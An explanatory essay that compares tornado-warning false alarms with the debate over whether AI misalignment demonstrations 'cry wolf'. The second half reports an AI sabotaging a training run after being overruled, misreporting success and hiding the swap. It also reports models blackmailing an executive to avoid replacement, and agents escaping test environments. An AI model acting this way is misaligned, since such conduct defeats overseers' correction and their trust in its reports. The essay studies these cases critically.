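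Spann hoped that people would respond better once false alarms became rarer. In 2017 he told a Rotary Club that the FAR had fallen from 80% to 20% (Pigott, 2017, *One good reason you should take future tornado warnings more seriously*). The Birmingham forecast office's figure for the three years after the outbreak was 58.3%, so 20% is probably much too low.

Alabama's forecasters had cut false alarms nearly in half, but David Nadler of the Huntsville forecast office said in Claims Journal's *Forecasters Look at Ways to Improve Alabama Weather Warnings* (2015) that better statistics do not necessarily change what the public thinks.

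### What people do before they shelter

People who hear a warning have to understand it, believe it, decide that it applies to them and find somewhere to go before they can take shelter. Many also look for confirmation. In Joplin, the National Weather Service team found that residents noticed between two and nine signs of danger before they sheltered. The man who noticed nine was driving to a restaurant when he heard the siren. He was alarmed to find the restaurant's doors locked, so he drove to another. The staff there seated him as usual, and he ordered a meal, then took shelter when the management told everyone to.

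Checking makes sense when most warnings are not followed by a tornado at any particular house, but people need something reliable to check. Rain hid the Joplin tornado until it was very close. At about 5:37, a local television presenter told people in the city to take shelter, then returned to regular programming. Soon afterwards, a presenter on another channel saw the tornado on a live camera and begged viewers to take cover. Some survivors told Kuligowski and colleagues that they moved because of her alarm.

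Donner and colleagues (2012) found that residents of three southern states judged alerts by whether a tornado was clearly present. People who judge past warnings by what they saw are likely to judge a new one by looking out of the window. Demuth and colleagues also cite the study for the concern that people confuse watches with warnings.

Demuth and colleagues asked whether people who fail to shelter are complacent, meaning that they ignore a threat and are unwilling to prepare for it. They interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that struck Adel and Albany, Georgia, about 12 hours apart in January 2017 and killed 16 people. All but one had kept track of the threat and acted on it, such as by setting up phone alerts, putting on shoes in the middle of the night, watching the radar, calling relatives or choosing a room to shelter in.

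The day before the tornado, a man they call Ken measured the distance from his house to the nearest trees to work out which room would be safest. On the night of the tornado, he stood outside watching the lightning and following the storm on his phone. He ran in when he heard the tornado, and it hit less than ten seconds later.

Many of the others had nowhere safe to go. Thirteen of the 23 lived in manufactured homes, and neither of the manufactured-home parks where people died had a storm shelter. One couple in Albany held on to each other in a closet, and the only stronger building they could think of was a Walmart some distance away. Researchers who asked only whether people had reached a safe place could count such a couple as ignoring the warning.

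The exception was Frank, who stayed in his recliner while his wife sheltered in the hallway. He said he had received many tornado warnings and the tornadoes had always gone around him. Demuth and colleagues call this optimism bias, because he believed there was a tornado but not that it would hit him. It also closely resembles a cry-wolf effect, since earlier warnings without damage had led him to stay in his chair. He said he would listen next time.

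The team defined complacency strictly, so although they found only one complacent person, a cry-wolf effect may still have made others slower to act. The interviews covered a single day with well-forecast storms, and the team does not claim that the results apply elsewhere.

Donna, who lived in a manufactured home in Albany, changed her response to the warnings within hours. Her phone went off all night, and she kept getting in and out of the closet. By morning she had decided to ride out the next storm and started cooking Sunday dinner. Then a television meteorologist named Albany's trailer parks and told people there to get to safety within an hour. She turned off the oven, urged her neighbors to leave and drove to a friend's brick house in the next county. The false alarms may have tired her, but she still acted on a message that specified the place and time.

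### Tired of alerts

Joseph Trujillo-Falcón, who studies weather communication at the University of Illinois, drew a similar conclusion in NPR Illinois' *Illinois' climate is changing. Should weather warnings change with it?* (September 2026). He said his team's research had linked warning fatigue more to how repetitive or ineffective warnings were than to how many there were. He also said that the cry-wolf effect is smaller than people expect, and that people who perceive more false alarms are *more* likely to shelter.

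He gave no figures, but the last point matches Lim and colleagues' survey of the Southeast, in which cautious people may have noticed more false alarms.

Trujillo-Falcón distinguishes an alert, which interrupts people, from a warning, which tells them what to do. He thinks people are tired because they get more alerts than warnings. In his view, a good warning names a reliable source, the start and end times, the exact place, the hazard and the harm it could do. Joplin's sirens could give none of this information, so residents had to look for it elsewhere, and he points out that checking takes time people could use to shelter.

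After Joplin, the National Weather Service team recommended a system of graded warnings, with an unusual signal for the most dangerous storms. Forecasters now add tags for "considerable" or "catastrophic" damage, and several Illinois counties use them to decide when to sound sirens. Grading reduces the number of loud alarms, but forecasters have to choose the right grade in time. On August 13, 2026, a thunderstorm in Bloomington-Normal did far more damage to trees than the area's tornadoes had in April. Forecasters did not add a damage tag to the warning until the storm had moved farther east, and the sirens did not sound because the winds fell just short of the county's 70-mph threshold.

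## What the field results imply for warnings about AI misalignment

Researchers who test artificial intelligence also issue warnings, and some critics accuse them of crying wolf. Many of their warnings rest on misalignment demonstrations, experiments in which an AI model pursues goals its developers did not intend, often under conditions designed to elicit this behavior. The worry is that after many harmless experiments and no disaster, officials and the public will ignore one that reveals a serious danger.

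### A demonstration from 2026

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested models from six companies in simulated offices, where they could read messages, edit files and run code. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ran experiments for a fictional research team. The message history showed that Gemini had objected to a planned training run and that the team leader had overruled it. Gemini found a gap in the software, replaced a key file with one full of zeros so that the run would change nothing, and reported success. It admitted the swap only when the leader asked direct questions.

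In 20 runs of this scenario, Gemini interfered without permission 19 times and hid it 11 times. One other model hid an intervention once. The remaining ten never hid one in 200 runs, although most sometimes interfered openly.

Lynch and colleagues call such cases "early warning signs" and say they are not real incidents. They searched for failures and tailored some details to particular models, so 11 in 20 is the rate for one scenario, not an estimate of how often Gemini sabotages its users. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test, and it may behave differently outside one.

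### The dispute over blackmail

The best-known demonstration is *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the study, 16 models from several companies each managed the email of a fictional firm. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Anthropic said that it knew of no such behavior in real use and that it wanted to give early warning of future harm.

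Fortune (2025) called the experiment "highly engineered". Later retellings were less precise. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board at Google Cloud, says that every model "burrowed into systems" it had no authority to enter, although in the blackmail scenario the researchers had given the models full access to the company's email.

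David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, told Fox Business the study was irresponsible. He said the researchers had reworked the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline, that they had left blackmail as "the only logical result", and that a year later nobody had seen such behavior "in the wild".

Sacks is right that the researchers kept revising the prompts to make harmful behavior more likely, and that they closed off the alternatives, for instance by making the rest of the board unreachable. Anthropic discloses both steps. But the prompt did not force the result, since GPT-4o blackmailed the executive in only 15% of runs with the same scenario and Llama 4 Maverick never did. Sacks also called the behavior a form of instruction, yet Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs when the researchers gave it no goal.

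His point about the wild is weaker now. Lynch and colleagues describe a real case in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code, to pressure him into changing his mind. Millar (2026) reports in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* that OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny* that in September Anthropic published an account of four security tests that were supposed to be isolated but reached real systems.

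Most of these incidents involved hacking, not blackmail, so whether they confirm the 2025 warning depends on how broadly one reads it. Under weather forecasters' rules, an 85-mph wind alone does not make a tornado warning correct. Nobody has agreed on such a rule for misalignment demonstrations, so both sides can cite the same incidents as evidence.

### Who makes the accusation, and who rejects it

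The accusation of crying wolf is older than the blackmail study. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would misuse it, for example to mass-produce misinformation. Critics have cited the episode as a false alarm ever since, although OpenAI's concern was misuse, not misalignment.

*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), published on the website of the campaign group Pull the Plug, makes the charge most directly. Jones argues that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to make them look powerful, that journalists repeat the claims without asking for evidence, and that people no longer know what to believe. He thinks some of the risks are real, including attacks on critical infrastructure, and complains that the hype distracts from them. But his list of failed predictions mixes warnings with boasts, such as Bill Gates's promise to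 end spam, and he offers no evidence that anyone has become less willing to act.

*The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem* criticizes demonstrations more directly, objecting that the companies control the evidence, the timing and the interpretation, so the public gets a warning without a neutral test. That describes some announcements fairly but fits the two demonstrations above poorly, because Anthropic released its code and Lynch and colleagues published their transcripts. Outsiders can rerun the experiments, though the scenario will be just as contrived.

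The most careful criticism comes from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, where one of Lynch's co-authors also works. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on "scheming", in which a model covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape research collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace went through recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting its signs. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that people who write elaborate AI scenarios may be doing something similar. They write that the blackmail study reveals little about how often models would resort to blackmail in a less contrived setting.

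Summerfield and colleagues want control conditions, fewer anecdotes and more cautious language, and they warn that work that isn't credible will hurt the whole field. They don't dismiss the danger or ask researchers to keep quiet, but they reject the idea that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic. Forecasters avoid this difficulty by estimating the chance of a tornado separately from deciding whether to warn. They can issue a warning at a 25% chance without claiming that the chance is 80%.

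Defenders of demonstrations reply that a stress test has a narrower purpose, which is to check a claim such as "this model never blackmails anyone." One failure disproves that claim, however odd the scenario. *What can be learned from scary demos?* says that conclusions about other settings require an argument that what researchers found in the model generalizes. That seems right, but headlines tend to omit that argument.

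In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) disputes the claim about motives. He points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the danger in 2013, before the company existed. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 10% or more. This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere. But sincere warnings can also turn out false, and residents can tire of them without doubting the motives of the officials who issue them.

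*How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that frequent false alarms are the right policy. If losing the flock is 100 times as bad as responding to a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth it. This is the all-or-nothing rule from the laboratory studies. One reader objected that the shepherd's neighbors have less to lose, perhaps only ten times the cost of responding:

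Shepherd: respond if the chance of a wolf is above 1 ÷ 100 = 1%, or a FAR below 0.99

Neighbors: respond if the chance of a wolf is above 1 ÷ 10 = 10%, or a FAR below 0.90

A warning with a 5% chance of being right is therefore worth giving, even though it isn't worth it for the neighbors to act on it. An AI company may be in the same position as the neighbors if delaying a model would lose it months of sales. It could ignore a misalignment warning even if it judged the odds correctly and trusted the researchers.

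### How the two kinds of warning differ

| | Tornado warning | Misalignment demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A tornado is likely here, now | A model can do this under set conditions |
| Deadline | Usually within the hour | None |
| Score | Hit or false alarm | None |
| Who responds | Households | Officials, developers and voters |
| Who warns | One main official agency | Companies, academics, government institutes and campaigners |
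| Effect of the response on the danger | None | Developers may remove the fault |

A demonstration of AI misalignment sets no deadline for the harm to occur, so it can't be counted as a false alarm, and no false alarm ratio (FAR) can be calculated. The percentages that researchers publish can't replace the FAR. A 96% blackmail rate, for example, measures how often blackmail occurred in one scenario, not the share of warnings that come true.

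Forecasts with dates are easier to score, but not by much. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will not make him wrong, and if it isn't, nobody will be keeping score. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* recommends scoring people's whole records of predictions, which could work for lesser harms. It would take patience. Suppose that someone issues ten unrelated warnings, each with a true 10% chance of harm:

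Chance that none comes true = 0.9^10 = 0.35

A perfectly accurate forecaster would have a better than one in three chance of looking like the boy in the fable.

The last row of the table matters because a good response to a warning about AI can spoil the forecaster's record. Sheltering doesn't stop a tornado, but retraining a model may stop the behavior that developers were warned about. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. If later models never blackmail anyone, the 2025 warning will look false to people who count only disasters, even if it helped to prevent one.

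The audiences differ too. A family decides in minutes whether to go to the basement, while a legislature takes months and can ask for more tests. Developers are perhaps closest to the air traffic controllers who kept responding to true alerts despite many false ones, since both have a professional duty and can check the alarm themselves. Most voters can't check it and depend on someone else to interpret the experiment.

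The public also hears AI warnings from many people at once. Within about a week in September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives", Hubinger gave his estimate, and Amodei called for slower development. Some of the people issuing warnings have products to sell, and ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asks what they stand to gain. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction advertise how powerful the technology is. Residents sometimes blame the weather service for sirens it doesn't control, and an academic who never predicted a disaster could likewise lose credibility because a company or a campaigner did.

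### What anyone has measured

A search of preprints found no study of how people respond to repeated warnings about AI, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest studies measured the effect of a single exposure.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard University. The median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew more about the subject changed their minds less (correlation −0.38), probably because they had heard the arguments before and made up their minds, rather than because of fatigue. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI experts read articles about safety. Their concern rose slightly, but the increase was too small to rule out chance.

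Both studies measured opinions, and neither followed people through repeated false alarms. Applying the weather results to AI is therefore an inference, and the sizes of the weather effects do not transfer.

### What probably carries over

The finding most likely to apply to AI warnings is that people look for confirmation before they act. Joplin residents noticed several signs of danger before they sheltered, and there is no reason to think that officials need fewer before they restrict an industry. A laboratory demonstration of misalignment gives officials little to observe, and they may wait for another laboratory to repeat it or for a real incident. Waiting is reasonable as long as confirmation comes before serious harm. In Joplin, officials waited for a sighting and sounded the second siren only as the tornado entered the city.

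Audiences are also unlikely to know how often AI warnings have been wrong. Residents barely knew their county's FAR, even though the weather service keeps exact records. No such record exists for AI warnings, so people's impressions must come largely from what others tell them. An accusation of crying wolf could then do damage even if there had been no false alarms. Evacuation split along political lines after a radio host cast doubt on the Hurricane Irma forecasts. This is a single case, but it resembles the AI dispute more closely than any comparison of counties does.

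The dispute over motives may matter for the same reason. Many residents defined a false alarm as a warning without good cause. Someone who shares that definition and believes companies issue warnings to sell software will count a warning as false as soon as it is issued.

Missed events probably reduce trust in AI researchers, as they do in forecasters. Researchers who withhold a worrying result for fear of crying wolf risk damaging their reputation if the harm occurs and people learn that they knew. The public's response to the next warning is harder to predict, because people in the online experiment became more cautious after unannounced disasters. An AI disaster that came without warning might make people trust the researchers less but fear the technology more.

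The research on near misses applies more to the tests that reached real systems than to simulations like the blackmail study, which put no real person in danger. After a test reaches a real system, a company could truthfully say either that its staff caught the problem or that the barrier it relied on failed. If the experiments with imaginary hurricanes are a guide, the second description will make people more careful.

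It is less clear that people would keep acting on warnings after their trust in the source had fallen. Dow and Cutter's evidence for this in South Carolina was weak, and residents there had an evacuation order to follow and satellite pictures to check it against. A demonstration of AI misalignment seldom comes with instructions or a way to check it. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, recommends distrusting AI companies while still heeding their warnings, calling the companies "lousy messengers" whom it would be foolish to ignore. It is unknown whether many people can do both.

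### The case for expecting a weaker response

Other field results support the critics. Simmons and Sutter linked a high FAR to more deaths, and Trainor and colleagues linked it to less sheltering. Both links have other possible explanations, but if false alarms are the cause, they weaken people's response even when a mistake could be fatal. The high stakes of AI would then not protect warnings about misalignment from the same effect.

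In the telephone survey, people's beliefs about false alarms explained almost none of the difference in sheltering. If the same were true of AI warnings, a poll asking people whether they were tired of them could show no problem while their willingness to act was falling. Sheltering also fell more than easier responses did. The equivalent for AI would be that officials kept holding hearings and developers kept publishing safety reports after each demonstration, but both became less and less willing to delay a release.
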